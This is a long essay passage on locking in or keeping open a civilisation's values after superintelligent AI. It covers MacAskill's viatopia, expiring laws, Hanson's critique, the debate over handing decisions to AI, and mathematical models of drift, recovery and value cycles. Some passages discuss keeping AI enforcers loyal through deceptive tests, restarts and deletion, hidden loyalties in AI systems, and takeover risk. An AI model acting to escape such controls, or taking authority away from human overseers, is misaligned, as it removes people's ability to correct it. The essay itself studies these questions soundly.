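All four designs would eventually face situations their founders never imagined. Is it torture to hurt a digital mind and then erase its memory of the pain? If someone makes a thousand copies of themselves, do they get a thousand votes? Whose wishes should count under CEV once people can merge their minds? Does a treaty still bind a country whose whole population has moved to another star? Whoever answers such questions would have much of the power that the founders thought they were giving to the rules.

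That power could easily go to whoever builds the AI. MacAskill notes that the most obvious arrangement for a project developing superintelligence is to give its governing board the final say when the AI's constitution is unclear or needs to change. The board could then change what the rules mean while still following them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution with complicated goals would probably prefer a central interpreter, with other AI systems checking that everyone follows its rulings. The interpreter could put a lot of effort into each ruling, and AI systems in different places would be less likely to develop conflicting versions of the institution's values. But a central interpreter is also a single point of failure, so they suggest having several that settle their disagreements before issuing a ruling. This would help if one was faulty, but not if they all shared the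 founders' prejudices.

Suppose the society asks an AI trained on its founders' views whether "person" includes digital minds. If the AI knows only what the founders knew, it will repeat their mistake. If it also learns what scientists have discovered since, it may rule differently, and someone will have to decide whether it has learned something or drifted from the founders' values. The founders could avoid that dispute by telling it to follow the best evidence about who can suffer, but then whoever chose the evidence would have great influence over the ruling.

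The interpreter is a digital mind, so a ruling that digital minds have rights might apply to it. The society keeps its AI systems loyal by restarting them, deceiving them in tests and deleting unwanted copies, and the ruling might make all of these practices illegal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be possible to design AI systems that such treatment does not harm. If that is not possible, the society will have to either give up some of the checks that keep its rules stable or continue mistreating the AI systems that enforce them.

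## The case for keeping values open

A society that fixes its rules before it understands digital minds may never be able to correct any mistakes in those rules. MacAskill thinks people today are probably making other moral mistakes just as serious, so he would put off any commitment that later generations could not undo.

MacAskill points out that thoughtful people have often been wrong. In an interview quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, he discusses Aristotle, who cared deeply about ethics and was ahead of his time on many questions, yet defended slavery because he thought some people could not live well without it. MacAskill expects later generations to find some of our confident beliefs equally appalling.

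Small chances of error on individual moral questions can add up to a large chance of getting at least one wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good future depends on ten separate moral questions, and that a society has an 80% chance of being right about each. If it locked in its answers now, it would have an 11% chance of getting all ten right (0.8¹⁰). If it waited until it was 95% reliable on each, the chance would be 60%. If a single mistake would ruin the future, waiting would be worthwhile even with an 80% risk of losing everything in the meantime. If each mistake instead removed a tenth of the future's value, waiting would raise the expected value only from 80% to 95% of the maximum, and would be worthwhile only if the risk was below about 16%. In both cases, the argument assumes that people become more reliable when they have more time.

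MacAskill also thinks openness would make the world safer while people were still deciding. In a passage from his book quoted on Crooked Timber, he argues that if everyone knew nobody was going to lock in their values, no group would feel pressure to do so first. Groups would have less reason to neglect precautions against an AI takeover or to resort to force. This would remove much of the fear behind early attempts to secure good values, provided each group trusted that the others would not lock in theirs.

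### The long reflection and viatopia

Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. In the first, people reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level. In the second, which he and MacAskill call the long reflection, they spend a long, safe period working out what is good. They take irreversible steps, such as settling the stars, only in the third stage.

Estimates of how long this would take range from "centuries" in Ord's book to perhaps a million years in a 2018 interview with MacAskill, both quoted in Hanson (2021), *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. In the interview that Stocker quotes, MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He considers that almost nothing for a civilisation that might last billions of years. Ten thousand years is 0.001% of one billion years.

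MacAskill's more recent goal is viatopia, a society on course for a near-best future. This goal is broader than the long reflection, which is one possible viatopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares such a society to a teenager who does not know what to do in life but can see that a good education will help.

MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found their designs repellent. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this would not be enough when superintelligent AI arrives, because many huge problems would come at once and people would need a way to choose between, for example, curing diseases sooner and slowing down to improve security.

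A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people eventually decide to pursue, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, and the ability to avoid war. It would keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win. It would also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

MacAskill gives an exact definition in the notes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. This definition does not strictly require openness. A society irreversibly committed to one vision would qualify if that vision had a 60% chance of being the best feasible one and a 40% chance of being worthless. MacAskill favours openness because he doubts that any present vision deserves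 such confidence.

A viatopia need not last long. MacAskill thinks superintelligent AI could do so much thinking that reflection might take little calendar time. Stocker illustrates this with figures from the argument that we may live in a simulation. All the human brains in history have performed about 10³⁶ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, so it could match them all in a millionth of a second. But Stocker doubts that moral philosophy is mainly computation. He also notes that people could set themselves on a bad course while building the computer.

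### Starting with a month

Few governments would agree to even a decade of restraint, let alone centuries. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests starting with a one-month pause. As an intelligence explosion begins, the leading country could pause its most advanced AI development for that long without losing its lead. By the end of the month, its leaders might see that they needed another, and later several more. They would make each decision with better information and AI advice than anyone has today.

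The same method could produce a constitution. Once there is human-level AI that reliably does what people want, the leading country could invite every other country to a one-month convention on questions such as the rights of AI systems and the ownership of space. If the delegates needed more time, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. The process might take months, or thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the thinking themselves.

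MacAskill presents this as a benign version of lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each secure period to gain a longer one. Jacob Watts, commenting on the essay, points out that such rulers keep going because they want the same thing throughout. The people in a convention may change their minds, so it is less clear why one period of reflection should lead to a longer one. MacAskill answers that a little reflection may show people how much more they need. That could well happen, but a month of talks might also convince a government that its rivals were stalling.

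Frequent renewals make a pause fragile. If a one-month pause had a 99% chance of renewal every month, it would have about a 30% chance of lasting ten years. Another commenter expects even the first month to meet opposition, because people who want rapid progress may see a short pause as the first step towards a very long one. The commenter does not think supporters should hide their hopes of extending it.

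### Laws that expire

MacAskill applies the same idea more widely by proposing that major laws should expire unless legislators renew them. In Forethought's essay on practical ways to improve the future, he cites a letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison. Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living generation, so every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and anyone who enforces it for longer does so by force and not by right. The US Constitution has no expiry clause.

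MacAskill's more successful example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary.

MacAskill would set temporary rules for the rights of AI systems, the use of space, and possibly the governance of a project to build AGI, since nobody yet knows enough to decide these matters well. In a society of fast-thinking digital minds, it might make sense for a law to expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. For those minds, 19 calendar years could contain many generations' worth of change.

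He suggests rules that delay large claims in space until countries agree how to divide them. A treaty might take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, or it might allow journeys beyond the solar system only for science. A new space law could include such a clause now without much opposition, because few governments expect to need it soon.

An expiry date is useful only if the parties can accept what happens when the law lapses. Intelsat's members all had reason to keep a working satellite network. But if a temporary ban on claiming stars expired without a replacement, the country with the most rockets could claim them, so it would have little reason to negotiate. The parties would need a fallback rule that favoured nobody and outlasted the agreement.

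### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill accepts that openness needs some lasting protection. A passage from his book quoted on Overcoming Bias describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He argues that if people left everything to competition, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress the rest. He considers certain forms of free speech crucial because they let better ideas spread. He also suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

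A permanent ban on locking in values probably does not differ in kind from procedural lock-in. Under the 2023 definition, the ban is itself a lock-in, because it rules out every future in which one creed prevails for good. It leaves far more futures possible than a state religion would, but a permanent democracy might do so too.

Keeping values open differs from lock-in only if later generations can also change the protections for openness. If they can't, openness is itself a mild form of procedural lock-in, even if the founders designed it to allow as many outcomes as possible. Protections that can be changed avoid this, but they guard much less well against tyranny. A democracy whose voters can abolish it faces the same difficulty.

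Watts also objects that MacAskill's conventions could cross this line without anyone noticing. He says that a world with conventions of growing length would gradually slide into lock-in, first for a month, then for a year, and so on. If each constitution lasts twelve times as long as the one before, the third lasts 12 years, the fourth 144 and the fifth 1,728. Everyone who negotiates the fifth will have grown up under the fourth, and may find it hard to imagine anything else.

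As with any procedure, these constitutions should be judged by the range of outcomes that the next convention could realistically reach, which depends on more than the length of each period. Even a one-year constitution could settle everything if it gave one government control of every army, while the next convention could still be free after 144 years if people had been allowed to criticise the constitution, run different kinds of communities, and choose their own delegates.

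Some people would object to openness even if it worked. Eric Schliesser, writing on Crooked Timber, complains that MacAskill and his allies presume to act partly as humanity's legislators without the consent of the living or the unborn. He argues that preserving many values in order to explore them is different from accepting that many people hold closed-minded or cautious moral views and do not want to explore. A community that regards its scripture as final might see an official commitment to open-mindedness as an attack on its faith. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, also notes that openness is a controversial value that later generations may regret, but still thinks it is the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. That seems right as long as the religious community may keep its scripture, since the community would then have to give up less under openness than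 under a rival creed.

### The danger of central power

Somebody would have to enforce the delay, and Hanson thinks a body with that much power is the most likely source of lock-in. He accepts that competition may eventually make values converge, but in his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book he guesses that they would converge much faster if central organisations or global mobs could regulate competition. He suspects that many people support such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose in competition. He does not accuse MacAskill of this, and he says more deliberation probably would not hurt, but he doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past.

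He goes further in attacking the long reflection. According to excerpts in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices, made by different people for similar reasons, often add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. The growth of cities around the car is one example, though not his. Preventing all such changes for centuries, he says, would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to world government. People would get used to a static world of moral debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small group could prevent that, and the regime might continue forever.

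One reply in the discussion is that a long reflection could allow most changes that would be hard to reverse, provided that they were reversible in principle and that the search for truth still guided society's long-term direction. Hanson answers that hardly anything except total extinction is irreversible if any amount of effort can go into reversing it. A rule against irreversible change therefore needs a threshold for how difficult reversal may be, and whoever sets the threshold decides how much of ordinary life to restrict. But the threshold could be high. For example, a ban on launching probes to other galaxies would interfere with far fewer people than a ban on new technology.

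Other participants defend the long reflection by comparing it with worse alternatives, such as human extinction or a world in which uploaded minds are edited under economic pressure until little of their humanity remains. Hanson described a future economy of brain emulations in his book *The Age of Em*, and some critics think he minds such futures less than they do. He replies that the emulation economy would contain much that he values. He would prefer it, even without constraints, to an *eternal* long reflection, and he is not confident that constraints chosen after a shorter reflection would improve it. The dispute is therefore partly about values and partly about whether reflection would make the future better.

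In his 2022 review, Hanson complained that MacAskill had not considered the danger from central power. MacAskill has since addressed this in his essay on practical steps, where he warns that putting one country or one project in charge of advanced AI creates a strong risk of autocracy. He prefers arrangements that divide power, such as a lead country with several AI companies and strong safeguards, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, or a fully global project. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, similarly proposes spreading power across more companies and countries while delaying superintelligence until 2040.

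Dividing power makes a takeover harder, but it also means more parties could break a pause, and each may want to speed up while the others wait. MacAskill is somewhat hopeful because American and Chinese leaders would both have reason to fear an economy that doubled every six months, and each would probably find out if the other accelerated. They could start with small steps that are easy to check, such as limits on new power stations, and continue as long as the other side did the same. AI companies doubt that they can slow down by themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

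### The costs of waiting

Waiting means that the people alive in the meantime miss out on benefits. Stocker asks why 500 generations should accept this for the sake of descendants further removed from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. A participant in the forum discussion gives the example of a cure for ageing, which might count as an irreversible change. Yet it is hard to imagine governments funding research on Alzheimer's disease while banning, for thousands of years, anything that let people live past 120.

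Another participant replies with Bostrom's argument that it would be worth spending millennia to reduce existential risk by a couple of per cent. Launching a superintelligence with today's values could be such a risk if wiser descendants would find those values terrible. The reply is strong for people who care about the distant future as much as the present, but it gives someone whose parent is dying now little reason to wait.

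Delay also prolongs exposure to any remaining dangers. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes alone at one in 10,000 per century, which would give civilisation about a 1% chance of being destroyed during a 10,000-year reflection. If the total risk were one in 1,000 per century, the chance would be nearly 10%. A long reflection therefore makes sense only once people have almost eliminated the risks they create themselves.

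Stocker thinks people could not hold such a reflection without first making the decisions it is supposed to consider. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government. Making the participants wiser might require enhancing their brains, and letting them live to see the result might require greatly extending their lives. Any group that expected others to defect and settle the galaxy would have a reason to leave first, so preventing this might require an authoritarian government. This objection is strongest against a reflection lasting thousands of years. A short pause on particular technologies would require fewer of these decisions, although it would leave less time to think.

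The people in charge might also reflect badly. Stocker argues that if Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the philosophers of the long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on. He imagines a society that reached the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, and asks whether its philosophers would admit that those minds mattered. More time would not help much if everyone with a say benefited from the same answer. Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer to find, since some good values may be incompatible. Even so, a society that expected no agreement could use the time to discover factual mistakes.

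### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly over whether humanity should ever let superintelligent AI direct its future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls support for this "handoverism". She quotes Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever be sure, and when most of humanity would get to consent. Ball (2026), an OpenAI executive giving his own views, discusses in *The Silent Consensus* how people could keep control of their institutions. In the lecture behind the essay, he said that people in the industry accept being sidelined by AI because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That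 AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once the evidence shows the cars are safer. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI, and his view that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both spoken against a handover. Anthropic said it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

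Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished letting it govern society from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

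Amodei's distinction is useful, but many separate tasks could together amount to governing. Castro cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within a few decades people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They might then still have the legal right to take decisions back but not know how to use it.

An open-ended handover to AI would be an extreme procedural lock-in, since it would settle who makes decisions while leaving almost all of those decisions open. MacAskill's argument about moral error seems to count against doing it soon, because people could be wrong about which AI to trust. Supporters can reply that a wiser mind is the best hope of correcting human mistakes. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposes a handover but thinks the alternatives people have suggested are either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of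 is not building superintelligent AI.

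## How a changing civilisation could stay good

Keeping values open lets later generations change their minds, but it does not guarantee they will change them for the better. MacAskill's viatopia has to stay good only until people have worked out what kind of future to aim for. A civilisation that never settled on final values would have to stay good for millions of years while its values kept changing.

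A changing civilisation could stay good in four ways. Its values could change without ever leaving an acceptable range. They could turn bad from time to time and then recover. They could go through a repeating cycle, with each set of values giving rise to the next. Or they could keep improving without reaching a final form. Writers on lock-in have said little about these patterns, but mathematicians, biologists and political thinkers have studied similar ones.

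### Wandering within good bounds

A civilisation's values could keep changing within good bounds without moving towards any particular end. One age might admire explorers and the next hermits, and neither need be better. The civilisation stays good as long as certain things never happen, such as slavery or the rule of one person over everyone else.

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics founded by Jean-Pierre Aubin, deals with systems that have to stay within limits. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) contrasts it with optimal control theory, which looks for the course of action with the best total outcome over time. Optimal control assumes that somebody is in charge, knows enough about the future to calculate those outcomes, and chooses a permanent course at the start. Nobody steers a whole society that way, so Aubin looks only for courses that never break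 the limits, and there may be many of them. This approach suits people who can't agree on the best future but can agree that some futures are intolerable.

The central concept is the *viability kernel* of a set of acceptable states *K*, which contains every state from which at least one course of action keeps the system in *K* forever. A state can be acceptable today and still lie outside the kernel. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) gives the example of a lake next to farmland. At some starting points, the lake is healthy and the farmers can make a living, but even the most severe controls cannot keep both the lake's health and the farmers' income within acceptable limits.

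A civilisation could be in the same position. Imagine that power becomes dangerously concentrated once one faction controls half of the world's armed forces. The largest faction has 42% and will gain four percentage points this decade. Its rivals can reduce that gain by only one point each decade, so it gains four points, then three, then two, and passes 50% in the third decade. If it had started at 38%, or had gained only three points in the first decade, it would have stopped at 48%. Whether its rivals still have time to stop it therefore depends on how fast it is growing as well as on its present share.

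The ordinary kernel also does not account for surprises. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) uses a stricter version to study epidemic control. A state belongs to the *robust* viability kernel only if a single strategy keeps the system within its limits in every scenario considered. Considering more scenarios therefore makes it harder for a state to qualify.

Values that drift at random will eventually cross any limit. Suppose that a society's values move one step along a line each generation, in a random direction, and become intolerable ten steps from the centre. Starting from the centre, they will take 100 generations on average to get there. If people make each step twice as likely to lead towards the centre as away from it, the average rises to about 4,060 generations. If the limits are 20 steps from the centre instead, the average is 400 generations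 without this correction and about 4.2 million with it. A modest tendency to correct mistakes is therefore far more effective when a society keeps well away from its limits.

Aubin makes a similar point about distance from the limits. He assumes that societies keep their existing rules until a crisis, and well inside the limits almost any rules will do. In his account, a society that reaches the limits must either find new rules that move it back from them or widen them. Widening the limits is reasonable if they were too strict, but a society whose values were getting worse would also be tempted to widen them. For example, people who had begun to enslave digital minds could decide that this had never really counted as slavery. The limits therefore have to be much harder to change than the values inside them.

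Staying within the limits may take constant effort or none at all. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016), a paper mainly about climate and the environment, compares humanity to people in a rowing boat on a river that flows through sunny and dark regions. In a "shelter", the boat stays in the sun without anybody rowing. In a "backwater", people can stay in the sun only by rowing again and again, and they can no longer reach a shelter. One possible backwater is a "machine world", in which people control nature in every detail after changing its ecosystems irreversibly. A democracy that survives only because its citizens keep foiling coups would be similar, since one careless generation could lose it.

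### Falling and recovering

A civilisation may not need to be good all the time if it can always return to being good. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) defines the *capture basin* of a target as the set of states from which a system can reach that target in finite time. A tyranny is in the capture basin of the good states if its people have some way to return to one.

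An example with invented figures shows how much good such a pattern could contain. Each century, a good civilisation has a 1% chance of turning bad, and a bad one has a 4% chance of turning good. Good periods then last 100 centuries on average and bad ones last 25. In the long run, the share of good centuries is

0.04 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 80%.

Whether this is a good future depends on how bad the bad periods are. If a bad century does four times as much harm as a good century does good, a future that is good 80% of the time has no net value (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0). People who think extreme suffering is much worse than happiness is good might therefore reject such a future.

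If a bad period can become permanent, the long-run share of good centuries falls from 80% to zero. Mathematicians call a state that a system can enter but never leave an *absorbing state*. Suppose a civilisation has a 0.1% chance of becoming permanently bad in each bad century. About 97.6% of bad periods (0.04/0.041) still end in recovery, and the civilisation can expect 41 good periods of 100 centuries each, or about 4,100 good centuries in total. But sooner or later a bad period will become permanent, and all the centuries after that will be bad.

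A span of 4,100 centuries is 410,000 years, which is longer than our species has existed so far but shorter than the millions of years some people hope for. This civilisation would have only about a 14% chance of avoiding permanent disaster for one million years.

If *a* is the chance of falling, *b* the chance of recovering and *c* the chance that a bad period becomes permanent, the expected number of good centuries is

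(1/*a*) × (1 + *b*/*c*).

With the figures above, the expected number of good centuries would roughly double with any one of three changes: halving the chance of a fall, doubling the chance of recovery, or halving the chance of a bad period becoming permanent. AGI could have its greatest effect on the last of these, by removing the mutinies and rulers' deaths that used to bring tyrannies down. If a bad period had a 4% chance each century of becoming permanent, the same as its chance of ending, the expected total would drop from 4,100 good centuries to 200.

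### Why the risks must shrink

No civilisation can survive a constant risk of permanent disaster indefinitely. If the risk is 0.1% a century, its chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is about 37%, and its chance of lasting 10,000 centuries is about one in 22,000.

It can have a good chance of lasting forever only if the risk shrinks quickly enough. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the chance of surviving every period is

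0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%.

Lock-in escape velocity works in the same way, so the calculation is as encouraging for a dictator as for a free society.

A risk can also approach zero too slowly to prevent eventual disaster. Suppose it is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and so on, always 10% divided by the number of the century. These risks add up to an infinite total, so disaster will happen eventually. But the civilisation would still have about a 47% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries and a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 centuries, or a million years. People who care about the next million years rather than eternity could settle for this slower decline.

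Some risks might shrink without much effort. Technological maturity would end the danger from new inventions, and settling distant star systems would keep many disasters from reaching everyone. But neither would protect against a flaw that every settlement inherited, such as a hidden loyalty in the AI systems they all used.

Reducing other risks might require people to live through a bad period first. Heitzig and colleagues call this the "lake dilemma". People in a boat on a lake can stay in the sun as long as they keep rowing, or they can cross a dark stretch of water to reach a shelter. One example is a switch to carbon-free energy that temporarily leaves poorer countries worse off. Kittel and colleagues add that the choice sometimes has a deadline.

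A world government with emergency powers could pose the same dilemma. It might be oppressive for a century but make later tyrannies much less likely. A civilisation that would otherwise face a constant risk forever could have good reason to accept this. But a would-be tyrant would make the same promise, and people might not be able to tell the difference until it was too late to refuse.

### Value loops

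A *value loop* is a repeating sequence of dominant values in which each stage gives rise to the next. Little has been written about value loops themselves. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher proposes the nearest field, a systematic study of the values that future civilisations might hold and how they might move from one set to another. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill mentions that a society could become locked into a narrow range of changing trajectories, such as cycles of boom and bust.

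Biologists know of many cycles in which three types of organism take turns doing best. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) reviews examples from microbes, marine organisms and side-blotched lizards. Among the lizards, aggressive males take territory from males that guard their mates closely. The guarding males keep out males that sneak in to mate, but the sneaking males succeed against the aggressive ones, whose territories are too large to watch. Such cycles are common in models where at least three strategies compete, including models of reward and punishment.

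Values could compete in the same way. A world might have three kinds of community. Trusting communities cooperate with everyone and spend little on policing. Exploitative communities prosper by cheating the trusting ones. Vigilant communities spend heavily on catching cheats, so they do better than exploitative ones but worse than trusting ones, which avoid that expense. Exploitative communities therefore replace trusting ones, vigilant communities replace exploitative ones, and trusting communities replace vigilant ones, as in rock-paper-scissors.

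The standard model of this kind of competition is called *replicator dynamics*. A group's share of the population grows if the group does better than average and shrinks if it does worse:

growth rate of a group's share = the group's payoff − the average payoff.

Suppose that the winner of each encounter gains 1, the loser loses 1, and encounters between communities of the same kind change nothing. If 50% of communities are trusting, 30% exploitative and 20% vigilant, an exploitative community has an average payoff of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The payoff is −0.1 for a trusting community and −0.2 for a vigilant one. The average over the population is zero, so the exploitative share starts to grow at 30% per unit of time. Once it is large enough, vigilant communities do best and their share grows.

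*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) shows that if winners gain more than losers lose, the swings get smaller and the three groups eventually settle into stable coexistence. If gains and losses are equal, the groups' shares cycle forever. In the example, each group's share would swing between about 18% and 52%.

If losers lose more than winners gain, the swings grow until nearly everyone belongs to one group at a time. The population approaches a heteroclinic cycle, which *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016) defines as a set of equilibria and the paths that connect them. It stays close to complete trust for a while, switches fairly quickly to almost complete exploitation, and then switches to vigilance. Each stage lasts longer than the one before, so eventually one could last long enough for people to think its values were locked in.

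Endless circling is fragile because it assumes an infinite population. In a finite population, chance widens the swings in each group's share until one group dies out and the loop stops. Exploitation wins permanently if vigilant communities disappear first, while trust wins if exploitative communities do. Whether a value loop ends in a good or bad lock-in could therefore depend on luck.

Some loops are sturdier. *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle* (2023) shows that interactions more complicated than pairwise contests can produce a self-sustaining loop. Geography can also help keep a loop going. *A trio of heteroclinic bifurcations arising from a model of spatially-extended Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2019) describes lasting spirals and turbulent patterns in which regions dominated by each type keep invading one another. A civilisation spread across many stars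 might behave like this, though if star systems were almost impossible to conquer, values would have to spread through ideas instead. All three values would survive, but some communities would always be exploited.

Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, described a loop of governments in his *Histories*. Kingship decays into tyranny until leading citizens overthrow the tyrant and set up an aristocracy. Aristocracy decays into oligarchy, the selfish rule of a few, which the people replace with democracy. Democracy decays into mob rule, and eventually the people accept a single master again. The good governments in this loop decay from within, whereas in rock-paper-scissors each group loses to a competitor. They decay when the founders, who remember the abuses they fought against, are succeeded by descendants who take the government's benefits for granted.

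Both loops contain stages that most people would find intolerable. Three of Polybius's six governments are bad, so if all six lasted equally long, people would live under bad government half the time. His loop also depends on people being able to overthrow a tyrant, which might be impossible if the tyrant had an army of loyal AI systems. If each tyranny had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, the loop would probably end within 14 rounds.

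A society's values could move in a loop that has no intolerable stage. The society might value liberty above all until many people felt lonely, then value community until many felt stifled, and then return to liberty, while always protecting basic rights. It would be mainly the protection of rights that kept the future good, and the loop would be one way of wandering within good bounds. It would be better than aimless wandering in that people could use each stage to repair what they had neglected in the previous one.

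### Open-ended improvement

The most attractive pattern is for values to keep improving. Danaher lists past changes that many people would consider improvements, such as growing opposition to torture and cruelty to animals, and the decline of the belief that slaves and women are morally inferior. But he allows that a change in values might take people further from the moral truth, or might only reflect new circumstances. People usually prefer their own values to their ancestors', and would probably do so even if values had been getting worse, so a civilisation needs better evidence of progress than approval of its own values.

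Improvement may also have a ceiling. If each century's changes bring a society closer to the best feasible future, later changes will matter less, and the society may gradually become unlikely to change its mind about anything important. Under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, this would be a gradual lock-in, though probably a welcome one. Improvement could continue forever only if there were always something much better left to discover.

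Trying new things can also be dangerous. Heitzig and colleagues describe a "dock dilemma", a choice between uninterrupted safety and the chance of something better later. Their example is a promising new technology with unknown risks.

This could limit improvement. For example, a society might have half the value it could have, and each reform might close a tenth of the remaining gap but carry a 1% risk of destroying everything. The first reform is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.54 (0.99 × 0.55). After 17 reforms, a society that had survived would be at about 92% of the maximum, and the expected loss from another reform would exceed the expected gain. It could sensibly continue only if it found safer ways to reform, such as trying each change in a single town first.

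### Institutions that correct mistakes

All four patterns work better if people can notice when things are going wrong and respond. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the main question in politics is how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule. He valued democracy because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed, not because he thought majorities were usually right. He also preferred small reforms to remaking a whole society at once, since people can compare the results of a small reform with what they expected and reverse it if necessary.

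Elections should make bad periods shorter, and small reforms should make irreversible mistakes rarer. But elections correct only what voters dislike, so if voters' own values have become worse, they will re-elect a government that shares those values. The correction then has to come from people with a different point of view, such as victims who are free to complain, judges who apply older commitments, or neighbours who live differently.

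Dividing power limits the damage one bad ruler can do. Polybius admired the Roman constitution because it combined kingship, aristocracy and democracy. The consuls, the Senate and the people could each obstruct the others, which slowed the decay that destroyed simpler governments, though Polybius expected Rome to decay eventually too.

Divided power can also obstruct recovery, because people who benefit from an injustice may be able to veto its removal. Suppose that in the recovery example, divided power halved both the chance of a fall and the chance of recovery. The expected total would rise only from 4,100 good centuries to 4,200. If divided power also halved the chance that a bad period became permanent, the total would double to 8,200. The strongest case for divided power is therefore that it can help prevent tyrannies from becoming permanent.

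On Crooked Timber, Eric Schliesser goes further, arguing that people who fear rigid values should think about the institutions and practices that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. He doubts that diversity requires the constant war that came with it in ancient China. He notes that Max Weber attributed the diversity of values to an advanced division of labour. Plato and the medieval philosopher al-Farabi traced it to the variety of human passions, which flourishes in democracies with free speech and no uniform education.

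Schliesser complains that MacAskill pays too little attention to such institutions and treats technology as the cause of lock-in. He says technology need not make values more alike, since writing led to an explosion of cultural variety. His point about writing is fair, but AGI, unlike writing, could also enforce the values it records. MacAskill does consider institutions, though. In a passage from his book quoted on Overcoming Bias, he calls for institutions that preserve "a plurality of values" and leave room for moral progress.

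The recovery example shows what variety could achieve. Suppose five independent communities are each good 80% of the time. The chance that all five are bad at once is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, so there would nearly always be a good community to offer refuge, set an example or help the others recover. Hanson, who thinks cultures now drift because failing ones rarely die out, would also welcome more variety. But on average one community in five would still be bad, so variety alone would not reduce the amount of oppression. The communities would also have to stay independent, which might require lasting protection against conquest.

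### What has to stay fixed

All four patterns face an objection that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise in their Forethought study. If a civilisation is almost certain never to enter any stable state, it must already have stabilised to some degree.

The arithmetic of shrinking risks supports them. A civilisation has an 81% chance of lasting forever only if its risk keeps halving, and we can't rely on luck to keep halving it for millions of years. Some lasting feature of the world would have to keep the risk falling.

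That feature could be a physical fact rather than a value or an institution. If the distance between stars makes conquest impossible, it protects variety without anyone having to enforce it. It may also be that no set of values can last forever, perhaps because even the most carefully designed AI systems eventually drift. In that case, no tyranny could be permanent. But accepting this means rejecting the claim that AGI makes very long lock-in feasible, for which the three have a strong case. Extinction would also remain a risk, since it is an absorbing state whether or not values can be locked in.

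So the objection largely succeeds, but it does not show that openness amounts to locking in a creed. A civilisation that wanders within good bounds has to keep those bounds. One that falls and recovers has to keep recovery possible, for example by ensuring that no ruler ever controls every army. One that keeps improving has to preserve people's ability to test ideas and reverse their mistakes. These protections could still allow a vast range of values. A value loop is much more restrictive. If only three sets of values can ever dominate, the loop is a global value lock-in by the three authors' definition, even though the dominant values never stop changing.

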